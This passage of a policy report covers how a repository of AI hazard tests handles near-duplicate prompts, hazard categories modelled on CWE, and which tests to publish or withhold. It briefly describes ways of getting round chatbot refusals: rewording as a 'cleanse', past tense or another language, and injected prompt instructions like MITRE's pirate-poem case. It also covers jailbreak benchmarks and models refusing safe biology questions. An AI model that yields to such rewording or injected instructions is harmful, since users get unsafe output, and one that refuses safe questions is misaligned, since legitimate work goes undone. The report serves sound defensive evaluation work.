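Weights don't stop every kind of manipulation. A contributor could change the fasting-plan scenario just enough to create a new cluster, such as by making the user a boxer trying to lose weight before a match. The repository can limit the effect by fixing the total weight of each subcategory, so that extra clusters about disordered eating share the same portion of the score. It should also publish its rule for forming clusters and apply it before looking at any system's results.

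The best policy is probably to delete exact copies, link other closely related tests, and use cluster weights in the official score. A repository with little money could run one randomly chosen wording from each cluster, which gives the same score on average but with less precision.

### When near-duplicates are useful

Only near-duplicate tests will reveal that a chatbot refuses a "strict fasting plan" but supplies a "seven-day cleanse". Kaur distinguishes between refusing particular phrases and avoiding the harm however someone asks, and recommends reporting how consistent a system is across different wordings. People have got around models' refusals simply by putting a request in the past tense or in another language.

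For this purpose the repository should write the paraphrases deliberately, keep them in one cluster, and report two figures. The first is the average failure rate across wordings, which reflects how often a user who asks once will see the chatbot fail. The second is the share of scenarios in which the chatbot fails on at least one wording, which is closer to what happens when someone keeps rephrasing a request until it works. The second figure is comparable only if every scenario has the same number of wordings. If a chatbot had an independent 10% chance of failing on each wording, it would fail at least once in 41% of scenarios with five wordings and 88% of scenarios with twenty.

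## How hazard categories are defined and revised

A test's category affects how much the test counts towards the score and how soon someone reviews it. The fasting-plan test could belong under self-harm or health advice, and the choice affects both. CWE's maintainers have been sorting software weaknesses into types for 20 years, and they have had to rename, merge and retire some of those types.

### Levels, views and labels in CWE

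CWE arranges weaknesses in a hierarchy with four main levels. Suppose a website has a calculator that runs whatever a visitor types as code. A visitor who types "2+2" gets 4, but a visitor who types a command can take over the server. Four CWE entries describe this mistake, from the most general to the most specific:

| Level | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, improper neutralization | Failing to make sure that data is well formed and safe before using it or passing it on |
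| Class | CWE-74, injection | Letting outside input change how another component reads a command or record |
| Base | CWE-94, code injection | Letting outside input change the code that a program runs |
| Variant | CWE-95, eval injection | Passing outside input to an instruction that runs text as code |

A programmer can tell from CWE-95 which instruction to look for, but from CWE-707 only that the program handled some data unsafely. MITRE therefore wants people to label vulnerabilities with base or variant entries where possible. To guide that choice, it marks every entry "Allowed", "Allowed-with-Review", "Discouraged" or "Prohibited". Injection is "Discouraged" because a more specific entry usually fits, according to MITRE's *CWE-74*. CWE-502, the type Meta assigned to the React flaw, is "Allowed".

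CWE also has views, which are selections of entries arranged for particular users. One view contains the complete hierarchy, and NVD's analysts normally use a shorter one with 130 weaknesses. An entry can have different children in different views. In version 4.19, CWE-74 had nine children in each of these two views, but only five were in both. A test repository could use views to show buyers a few broad hazards and show clinicians the detail within self-harm, without relabeling the tests.

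### How an entry is added and retired

Anyone can propose a new weakness for CWE. Under MITRE's *External Submissions Review Phases*, the submitter first sends a name, a short description, references and a list of related entries. The CWE team checks these and posts the proposal on GitHub, where community members can comment. If the team accepts the idea, it asks for more than ten further details, such as code examples and ways to prevent the weakness. It assigns the weakness a number only after reviewing all of these details.

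CVE assigns identifiers early, even in doubtful cases. CWE can assign them later because a new type of weakness is less urgent than a new flaw, and a badly defined type could lead to thousands of mislabelled records. A test repository should likewise assign identifiers to tests early and to categories late.

A single CWE entry can take a lot of work. One of the latest, about differences between a simulated chip and the finished design, came from a working group of 26 people, who used AI to draft parts of it. MITRE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* warn that a proposal in a less developed part of CWE may require reorganising many existing entries.

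MITRE updates CWE three or four times a year. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). The others include views and "groupings", which MITRE called categories until it concluded that people were confusing them with classes. In September 2019, CWE had 1,189 entries, of which 808 were weaknesses (MITRE, 2019).

When MITRE retires a CWE entry, it keeps the page under the same number, adds "DEPRECATED" to the name and prohibits its use for new vulnerabilities. Each retired weakness should point to its replacement, according to MITRE's *Deprecated Entries*. OpenCVE's *Weaknesses* reproduces some of the explanations for why entries were retired. For instance, CWE-423 duplicated CWE-441, and CWE-249 had accidentally combined several weaknesses. Someone who finds CWE-249 in an old report can still look up what happened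 to it.

MITRE may be too reluctant to retire entries. *Has CWE Jumped the Shark?* (Jericho, 2025) criticises several that are oddly specific and little used. CWE-33 describes an attack on file paths that uses four dots, though two dots usually work. CWE-5 covers unencrypted data on one Java platform, although a general entry for unencrypted data already exists. In version 5.0 MITRE rewrote both descriptions but kept the entries.

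Unlike an unused CWE entry, which is mostly clutter, a hazard category with very few tests can distort a score. If a repository gives 13 categories equal weight and one contains only three tests, each failed test in that category adds 2.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

### How often weakness types are missing or wrong

The best evidence comes from the Top 25, MITRE's annual ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The 2025 edition covers 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. The publishing CNA had supplied a weakness type for 67% of them, up from 53% the year before, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). CISA or NVD may have added types to some of the others.

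Many of the types people supply are too general. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that software flagged 9,468 records, or 24%, for review because their types were too abstract, were often misused, or didn't match keywords in the record's description. The keyword list is imperfect and some flagged types were correct, so the 24% isn't an error rate. MITRE asked the 281 responsible CNAs to check their records, and 170 replied about 2,459 records. MITRE counts the corrected and confirmed types in one total, so the true error rate remains unknown.

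NVD's analysts also compare their choices with those of individual CNAs. NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports 59.5% agreement with VulnCheck, a security firm that is also a CNA, but the figure is imprecise because the sample was only about 40 records. Some disagreements were about completeness. For one flaw, VulnCheck had listed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. NVD's analyst chose an attack on the database instead and noted that VulnCheck had not listed every weakness involved.

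Another disagreement looks like a typo. VulnCheck gave CWE-1282, which concerns data stored in the wrong kind of memory, and the analyst gave CWE-1284, which concerns programs that don't check a quantity in their input. A test repository could catch such errors by asking contributors for a category's number and name and having software check that they match.

### How relabelling moved the Top 25

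MITRE ranks each weakness by multiplying its frequency by its average severity:

score = 100 × F × S

For each weakness, *F* is the number of records with that weakness and *S* is their average CVSS rating. MITRE rescales both so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A weakness can therefore move up or down the ranking just because MITRE has changed how it counts records.

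Before 2025, MITRE converted weakness types to the 130 in NVD's short view. It replaced a type outside the view with its nearest ancestor there, or left the type out if it had none. In 2025 MITRE stopped converting types, and CWE-269, improper privilege management, dropped out of the Top 25 with 219 records. If MITRE had still added the records of CWE-269's more specific children, it would have had 633 records and an *F* almost three times as high. MITRE thinks CWE-269 would then probably have stayed in the Top 25.

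Six weaknesses entered the 2025 list and six left, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Three kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, entered at 11th, 14th and 16th place. Four of the six newcomers had been missing from the 2024 list only because of the old method, so someone comparing the two lists might wrongly conclude that programmers had suddenly started making these mistakes. The 2024 list also followed a change of method, and only three weaknesses kept their places, according to MITRE's *2024 key insights* (2024).

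Using the types as supplied gives a more accurate picture, but it also lets people's poor labelling habits affect the ranking. Improper access control, a pillar, entered the list at 19th, although MITRE says pillars are rarely useful for labelling vulnerabilities. One large CNA had often listed both the correct specific weakness and its parent, so MITRE removed the parents to avoid distorting the ranking. A test repository would have a similar problem if contributors labelled the fasting-plan test both "self-harm" and "disordered eating" and the software counted it twice under self-harm.

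Labelling seems to be improving. "Discouraged" entries received 5.4% of the labels in the 2025 Top 25, down from 10.2% in 2024. Part of the fall comes from the new method, but MITRE also found a reduction under the old method.

### Whether model behaviour belongs in CWE

In April 2026 MITRE added a view for AI products. It contains 17 weaknesses, most of which also occur in ordinary software, such as the unsafe unpacking of data that caused the React flaw. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists four that are specific to AI:

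- CWE-1039: an image or audio recogniser doesn't cope with inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
- CWE-1426: a product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427: a product builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass as the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434: a product runs a model with settings that cause too many errors.

CWE-1427 is close to traditional code injection. In MITRE's example, a program prompts a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user adds an instruction to write a pirate poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes one. The programmer can prevent this by accepting only properly formed CWE numbers.

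CWE-1426 is the closest match for the fasting plan case. It applies when a product doesn't adequately check a model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. If a developer's policy forbids fasting plans for people with eating disorders and nothing checks the replies, the chatbot arguably has this weakness. But a chatbot that gives out bomb instructions or somebody's home address could have it too, so CWE-1426 is far too broad to serve as a hazard category.

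There is a reasonable argument for adding more specific entries to CWE for harmful model behaviour. MITRE points out that most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data. On that view, it shouldn't matter that a chatbot learned to write fasting plans from its training data rather than being programmed to.

The argument against treating hazard categories like CWE entries is that a CWE entry should identify a mistake. MITRE tells submitters to avoid focusing on the attack, the missing protection or the technical impact. "Gives a fasting plan to someone with an eating disorder" describes a harmful result but not the mistake that caused it. The model may have ignored an earlier message, its training may have included too few examples of disordered eating, or a filter may have failed. Outsiders usually can't tell which. MITRE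 acknowledges that even in AI security, it is still difficult to separate common attacks from the weaknesses behind them.

The second argument is stronger for hazard tests. A buyer wants to know what harm a chatbot might do, and its developer wants to know why. A single list can't serve both purposes well, because one cause can produce many harms and a harm can have many causes. A repository should classify tests by harm. Once somebody has found the cause of a failure, the repository should record it separately, with a CWE number if one fits.

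### Current categories of AI hazards

AILuminate classifies tests by the harmful content they might elicit. Four of its 12 categories concern crime: violent, nonviolent and sex-related offences, and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. Ghosh and colleagues divide the 12 into physical, nonphysical and contextual hazards, the last of which depend on the situation. Self-harm is a physical hazard, for example, and specialised advice, which covers health, elections, finance and law, is a contextual one.

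Short lists like this are easy to grade against and explain, but they hide differences within each category. A chatbot could be excellent on tax questions but dangerous on medical ones, and its grade for specialised advice would average the two. Version 1.0 also has no category for bias, which Ghosh and colleagues discuss as a possible addition.

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, records the flaw, the harm, the tactic and the impact separately. Longpre and colleagues designed it partly because existing reporting systems use incompatible categories. If a user got the fasting plan by calling it a "cleanse", a report could list self-harm as the harm and the rewording as the tactic. A researcher could then find other failures involving the same tactic, whatever the subject.

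A test repository could use both approaches by keeping separate fields in each test's record and calculating category scores from the harm field alone.

### One label or several

Suppose a repository has 100 tests that clearly concern self-harm, 100 that clearly concern health advice, and 20 about disordered eating that could go in either category. A chatbot fails 5 of the self-harm tests, 10 of the health tests and 10 of the 20 about disordered eating. Its category scores depend on how the repository labels those 20 tests:

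| Label on the 20 tests | Self-harm failure rate | Health advice failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm only | 15/120 = 12.5% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Health advice only | 5/100 = 5% | 20/120 = 16.7% |
| Both, at full weight | 15/120 = 12.5% | 20/120 = 16.7% |
| Both, at half weight | 10/110 = 9.1% | 15/110 = 13.6% |

With a single label, the choice of label determines which category looks worse. Using both labels at full weight avoids that choice and suits a reader who wants to know how the chatbot did on everything related to self-harm. However, adding up the two categories then counts some tests twice, giving 35 failures in 240 tests (14.6%) when the chatbot failed 25 of 220 (11.4%). Half weights keep the total correct, but half a self-harm test is hard to explain to a buyer.

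The simplest solution is to give each test one primary label, which determines the category it counts toward in the overall score, and any number of secondary labels. The repository can then publish an extra figure for all tests with self-harm as a primary or secondary label.

The repository also needs a written rule for choosing the primary label. For the fasting-plan test, the rule could classify a request as self-harm if the user mentions or shows signs of an eating disorder, and as health advice otherwise. This fits AILuminate's standard, which lists disordered eating under self-harm.

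### What happens to scores when tests move

Suppose a chatbot fails 10 of 100 tests in category A and 30 of 100 in category B. The maintainers then move 20 tests from B to A, including 12 that the chatbot had failed.

| Category | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10/100 = 10% | 22/120 = 18.3% |
| B | 30/100 = 30% | 18/80 = 22.5% |
| Total | 40/200 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |

The chatbot now looks almost twice as dangerous in A and noticeably safer in B, although its replies have not changed. If the overall score is the average of the category scores, it also changes, from 20% to 20.4%.

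Reclassification can even make both categories look better. Starting from the original figures, suppose the maintainers move 20 tests from A to B, and the chatbot had failed 4 of them. Its failure rate falls to 6 of 80, or 7.5%, in A and to 34 of 120, or 28.3%, in B. Both rates fall because the chatbot failed the moved tests more often than it failed A's tests overall, but less often than it failed B's. A developer who knew its own results could look for and propose such moves, so the maintainers should decide where tests belong without looking at any system's results.

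After a move, the repository should recalculate old category scores and publish them beside the originals. This requires the result of every test. If the repository had recorded only that the chatbot failed 30 of 100 tests in B, then after 20 tests left, it could place the new failure rate only between 12.5% and 37.5%. For confidential tests, the repository can keep individual results private and publish the new totals.

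Users also need time to adjust to revisions. Version 5.0 of CWE changed the data format in ways that could break existing software, so MITRE also released the update in the old format, as version 4.21. A test repository could similarly publish scores under both the old and new categories for a year.

Old results are easier to follow if identifiers don't depend on categories. A test called "SH-017", for self-harm, would be misnamed if it moved to health advice. CWE's numbers have no such meaning, so MITRE could rename view 1000 from "Research Concepts" to "Complete Weakness Hierarchy" without changing its number. But if a category's meaning changes substantially, the repository should retire its number and issue a new one. It should never reuse a retired number, because someone could then mistake old results about self-harm for results about fraud.

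The repository should also publish a crosswalk, a table that matches its old categories with its new ones and with those of other collections. Categories rarely match exactly. In an early study comparing CWE with weakness descriptions from three outside collections, MITRE needed ten labels to describe how well they matched. A test repository could manage with fewer, but it should at least show whether two categories are the same, one contains the other, or they partly overlap. For example, AILuminate's specialised advice category contains health advice, so readers should not treat its grade as equivalent to a health score from another benchmark.

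### Hazards that fit no category

Suppose someone submits a test in which a chatbot encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends. None of AILuminate's 12 categories clearly covers it. If the repository puts the test in the nearest category, that category's score will be harder to interpret. If it rejects the test, the repository won't show how common the problem is.

NVD's analysts have two labels for vulnerabilities they can't match to a specific weakness. "NVD-CWE-Other" means the short view has no suitable weakness, and "NVD-CWE-noinfo" means there isn't enough information to choose one. A test repository needs the same distinction so that its maintainers know whether to ask the contributor for more information or reconsider the list of categories.

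If a good test fits no existing category, the maintainers should admit it under "other", run it on every system and report the results separately. At each release, they can check whether several of these tests cover the same harm and whether that harm deserves its own category. Adding a thirteenth category to 12 equally weighted ones would reduce each existing category's share of the overall score from 8.3% to 7.7%, so the maintainers would need to recalculate earlier scores. They could do that immediately for any system on which they had already run the "other" tests.

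## Which tests to publish and which to withhold

Once the fasting-plan test has passed review and been given a category, the repository's maintainers have to decide who may read it. There are three reasons to keep a test secret. Its content might help someone do harm, developers might train their models on it, or it might expose a flaw that a developer needs time to fix. Each reason calls for a different remedy and a different end date for the secrecy.

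| Reason for secrecy | Remedy | When the secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|
| The content could help someone do harm | Show it only to vetted people who need it | When the information is no longer dangerous, which may be never |
| Models could train on it | Hold it back from developers and the public | When the test no longer counts towards a score |
| It exposes a live flaw | Tell only the developers who can fix it | On a date set in advance, or earlier if a fix is ready |

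If the repository marked all such tests "confidential" with no further detail, it might publish a dangerous biology test once that test no longer counted toward the score, or withhold a harmless one for years.

### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

The third reason has long applied in software security. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. This waiting period, called an embargo, lasted four days for the React flaw, but 90 days is a common limit. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial by a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software. The team would publish a flaw after 90 days, whether or not the supplier had fixed it, unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

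Some embargoes have no deadline. Anthropic's bug bounty policy, for example, asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw in its systems until the company gives written permission.

Deadlines are also hard to keep when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. It normally aims to publish details after 90 days or once a fix is out. In an early review of Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline and still undisclosed, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Publishing on time would expose users who have no fix, but waiting defeats the purpose of the deadline.

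An embargo also helps only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Stanley (2026) coordinates vulnerability reports for large software projects, and writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the number of reports is overwhelming the team's private process, even though it already limits embargoes to 90 days. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop embargoing such reports. In a reply with the same title, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree.

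Governments still recommend coordinated disclosure. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on 15 July for companies that want to set up a disclosure programme. The guidance includes wording to protect researchers from legal action.

The practice suits AI models less well. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a model may require retraining it, which can take longer than correcting a few lines of code. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't be fixed centrally at all. The developer can release a better version, but the old copies will keep the flaw, so an embargo would achieve little.

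A repository should therefore embargo a test only when it exposes a specific flaw that a developer can fix, and always with an end date. Its maintainers should also consider how easily someone else could write the same test. Anyone could quickly think of the fasting-plan test, so withholding it would give developers no useful head start.

### Telling several developers at once

A researcher who finds a flaw shared by ten chatbots may have to fill in ten forms to tell all the developers. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to replace these with a single form. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that even experienced researchers often didn't know where to send a report, and they found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two had a place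 for reporters to state whether they had made the flaw public or were about to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

FLARE-AI's form begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. The answers to the first two determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. The report is machine-readable, and the reporter can download it without sending it to anyone.

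FLARE-AI was released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, and most of its automatic delivery doesn't work yet. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that FLARE-AI delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the others, it produces a list of recipients and a file to download. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and found confusing terms, which the team corrected. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

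If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing such material can be a crime even if it is kept as evidence. Most of the surveyed systems gave reporters little or no guidance about this.

A test repository must ask contributors the same question before they upload anything, because by the time a reviewer noticed illegal material, the repository would already possess it. Tests of image generators pose a further problem, because a test that makes a system fail could create illegal images. Text prompts are different, and AILuminate includes a category for child sexual exploitation. Laws vary between countries, so a repository should take legal advice and leave this category to a specialist organisation.

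### CVE's publicity rule

The CVE Program's rules allow secrecy only temporarily. A CNA can reserve an identifier during an embargo, but must reject it if the vulnerability never becomes public. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a vulnerability it plans to keep secret, unless someone else has disclosed the vulnerability or will. Every record needs a public reference other than the record itself, and that reference must be online by the time the record appears. The rules don't set the length of an embargo, but each CNA must publish a disclosure policy.

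The publicity rule suits CVE, but a hazard repository can't adopt it, because a dangerous biology test might stay secret permanently and still affect a public score. People who rely on the score need to know the test exists. CVE lets a CNA put additional details behind access controls, as long as the basic information is free to read without a login. A repository could extend this idea by giving every secret test a public identifier, a broad category, a date and the names of its reviewers.

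### Publishing the description but not the content

Publishing a test in full lets anyone check it, rerun it and suggest corrections, but it doesn't stop people from misusing the test or training models on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into about half of the 31 models they examined.

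A repository can instead publish a description of a test and restrict access to its content. Maple and colleagues did this for a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, first unmodified and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. They published the scoring rubric, the types of attack, each system's overall result and the scorer's error rates. They withheld the rewritten prompts, the code and the identity of the attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can see this material under controlled conditions.

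Their method for deciding what to withhold is useful for other repositories. They treated each publication as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had a lawful use. They also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or materials, because publishing information adds less risk if they mainly lack materials.

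How much Maple and colleagues plan to publish depends on the hazard. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and Maple and colleagues plan to publish those results once they can give margins of error.

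That condition matters because there were only 24 original requests per hazard. A system that failed 3 of 24 would have a measured failure rate of 12.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 31%. A reader might wrongly conclude that it was much more dangerous than a system that failed only 1. The reason for withholding a result here was that it was unreliable, which is separate from the three reasons for withholding a test.

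Restricted access fails if someone with access leaks the content, or if the maintainers admit only friendly reviewers. Vetting people and keeping the material secure also costs money.

### Practice and held-back sets

A repository can limit training on its official tests by publishing a practice set and withholding the official set used for scoring. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons drew AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per hazard category in each set. It also kept reserve prompts that it could rotate into the official set.

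Random selection makes it possible to detect training on the practice set. If a chatbot fails 2% of the practice prompts and 6% of the official ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than about half a percentage point. Within one category of 1,000 prompts, it would rarely produce a gap larger than about 1.7 points.

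Near-duplicates weaken this protection. If one version of the fasting-plan test is in the practice set and another is in the held-back set, training on the first will probably improve the result on the second. Spiesberger and colleagues found that kind of spillover in tests of ability. MLCommons let its suppliers write several prompts from one original idea, so related prompts could have ended up in both sets. A repository should put each cluster of related tests entirely in one set, chosen at random.

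The held-back set can also leak during testing, because a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every prompt in readable form. Even a developer that promises not to keep the prompts could keep them by accident.

### Canary strings

Maintainers can attach a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to their tests, as BIG-bench did. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model later reproduces the string, it was probably trained on the tests.

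Canary strings help honest developers avoid training on the tests by accident, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a developer who wants a higher score can ignore them. A string is also lost when someone describes a test in their own words on a forum. If a model can't reproduce the string, that is therefore only weak evidence that it never saw the tests.

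*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, attaches the same string to its public repository and its private tests. The rationale is that if a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the repository, the private tests must have leaked. But it would be very hard to show that a developer had never copied a public repository, or a website that quoted it. Using a different string for each set would make it much clearer whether the private tests had leaked.

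*AgentFairBench* also looks for near matches to its canary string, in case a model reproduces it imperfectly. But 22 of the string's 28 characters (79%) are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that had seen only the name could guess those characters, so the software should count only matches closer than 79%. A longer random string would avoid the problem.

### Cryptographic commitments

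Maintainers can change a secret test after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders detect this. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter produces a completely different code. The repository publishes the code while keeping the test secret. An auditor who is later shown the test can recompute the code and confirm that the text is the same. Someone might guess a short test and check the guess against the code, so the repository should add a secret random number to the text before hashing it.

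Anthropic publishes such codes for software flaws that are still under embargo. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes using them for secret benchmarks, so that the owner can prove a model was scored on the same test set the auditors checked.

Auditors may have time to read only a sample of the tests, and maintainers who choose the sample themselves could pick their best ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The repository registers the codes of all its tests with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network produces a random number that nobody could have predicted, which determines the sample. The method works as long as not enough of the network's operators collude to control the number and at least one of the required servers is honest.

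If *k* of *n* tests are bad and the auditors read *m* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad test is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a sample of 100 from 1,000 tests, the chance is over 99% if 50 tests are bad, 65% if ten are bad and 10% if only one is. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread problems and poor at finding isolated ones.

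Maintainers could also draw several samples and show only the best. With ten bad tests, five attempts would raise their chance of drawing a sample with no bad tests from 35% to 88%. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the auditors fix a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server will register only one list of tests under that name.

A commitment doesn't prevent leaks or show that a test is valid. The sampling method also can't show that the maintainers registered every test they use. If the auditors publish their sample, those tests are no longer secret, so the repository must replace them or restrict the audit to people who will keep them confidential.

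### Custodians and agreements with providers

A custodian keeps the secret tests, runs them on each system and publishes the scores. MLCommons does this for AILuminate. A custodian stops developers from choosing which tests to report, but everyone has to trust it to run the tests fairly and keep them secret.

Running the tests also requires permission. Thousands of requests for weapons or fraud advice look like abuse, and a provider's automatic systems may block the account that sends them. MLCommons therefore makes direct agreements with providers that allow it to submit harmful test prompts. It says that no academic benchmark has such agreements, which puts small research groups at a disadvantage. A repository could help these groups by running approved tests for them.

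Under these agreements, the provider knows which requests are tests, so it could send them to a safer version of its chatbot than the public uses. An agreement should require the provider to test the public version, and the custodian should repeat a small random sample of the tests through ordinary accounts where the provider's terms allow it. The agreement should also forbid the provider from training on the prompts and set a deadline for deleting them.

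The agreement must also settle who can block publication. If providers could withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results would come mostly from systems that did well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer with the right to block the findings could still have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates, so readers would at least know that a result was missing. For a benchmark, a better rule is to make providers decide whether to allow publication before testing starts.

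Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, tested a way to hide prompts from a model's developer. They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chips also produce a signed record of the software running on the machine. The developer and the tester check this record and approve each other's code. They then send the encrypted model and prompts to the enclave, which runs the test and releases the agreed results.

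In the first pilot, Google supplied a small, older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The testers ran it on reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

In the pilot, the testers still had to trust Google. An enclave is secure if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against its users, but here the cloud company was also the model's developer. Google's services also verified the signed record, and the testers couldn't inspect all of Google's code. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, but less well against a developer determined to read the prompts. Using an independent cloud company would make it more convincing. The technology slows testing very little, and most of the delay comes from legal agreements and code review.

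### Dangerous biology and cyber tests

AI developers usually publish the results of tests on dangerous biology without the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) found little consistency between companies' reports and proposed a standard list of details to include. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a model from Meta, names the biology tests used and states that they don't cover every ability that could help someone cause harm. A reader can look up the named tests and judge their quality without the report including any dangerous content.

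SecureBio, a US nonprofit, has gone further in separating levels of danger. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 questions into three groups. A model should refuse to answer the 249 most dangerous questions for general users. Another 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, which a model might discuss with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are safe, and a model that refuses them is too cautious. SecureBio offers the benchmark to developers to use before they release a model, and publishes a tracker of how often leading models refuse.

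These groups mainly determine which answers a model should give to different people, but a repository could use similar groups to decide who may read its tests. Vetted scientists might see the tests in the middle group, while only a few biosecurity specialists could see those in the most dangerous one.

In cyber security, the sharing of findings has widened. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could find and fix flaws. Confidentiality agreements initially restricted what they could share. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners had asked for the agreements and that Anthropic later relaxed them. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing.

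The difference between the two fields is reasonable. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once people install the fix, and they can't install it without hearing about the flaw. Dangerous biological knowledge has no equivalent fix, so the risk may last as long as the knowledge does.

### The case for openness

Outsiders have found serious errors in published material because they could read it. JFrog showed that the SQLite advisories were false, and FutureHouse found doubtful answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A secret test with an unfair scoring rule might distort scores for years. A developer that can't see the test can't reproduce a failure on it or show that the scorer was wrong.

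A test needs scrutiny, but only some people have to see it. Publishing a practice set allows much of this scrutiny. If the maintainers divide the tests at random between the practice set and a withheld set, and experts find errors in 5% of the practice tests, the withheld tests probably have a similar error rate. Auditors can then check a sample of the withheld tests directly.

This reply is weaker for dangerous tests, which have no public half to inspect, so their quality depends on reviewers whom the maintainers choose. Maple and colleagues promise access to authorised outsiders, but a member organisation of MLCommons carried out the only review they describe. An independent body should appoint at least some of the reviewers and publish how many tests the reviewers read and how many errors they found.

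On balance, a repository should publish a test unless someone can name which of the three reasons for withholding it applies. That person should also record when the secrecy will end or next be reviewed.

### A decision procedure

A repository could ask four questions about each test, in this order:

1. May it legally possess the test and the replies that the test is likely to produce? If not, it should refuse the submission before upload and direct the contributor to the authorities.
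2. Could the test, its scoring guide or the replies help someone cause serious harm? If so, only vetted people should see the dangerous parts, and the repository should review the restriction at fixed intervals.
3. Does the test expose a specific flaw that a developer can still fix? If so, the repository should notify every affected developer and publish by a fixed date, such as 90 days later, if the second question allows it.
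4. Will the test count towards an official score? If so, the repository should hold it back until it retires the test. Otherwise it can publish whatever the earlier answers permit.

The fasting-plan test passes the first question easily. On the second question, the conversation contains no dangerous information, but a failing reply might include a detailed fasting schedule that could hurt a vulnerable reader. The repository can publish the conversation and the scoring rule, and replace such schedules with short descriptions. On the third question, many chatbots might fail, but the test doesn't depend on a hidden fault in any one product, so an embargo would do little good.

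The fourth answer depends on which set the test belongs to. The fasting-plan test is a good practice test because it is simple to understand and others could easily invent it. The held-back set should cover disordered eating with different scenarios. A chatbot that passes the fasting-plan test but fails most of the held-back tests on disordered eating may have learned one conversation without learning to recognise a vulnerable user.

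A contributor whose biology test covers a subject too dangerous to describe publicly shouldn't submit it through a public website like GitHub, where it would be visible before anyone had checked it. The submission page should first ask about dangerous content and send the contributor to a biosecurity organisation that has agreed to act as custodian. If the custodian is legally allowed to hold the test, its specialists would consider the worst harm that the question, the scoring guide and a correct answer could realistically cause. Even the question alone might show someone which problem to work on.

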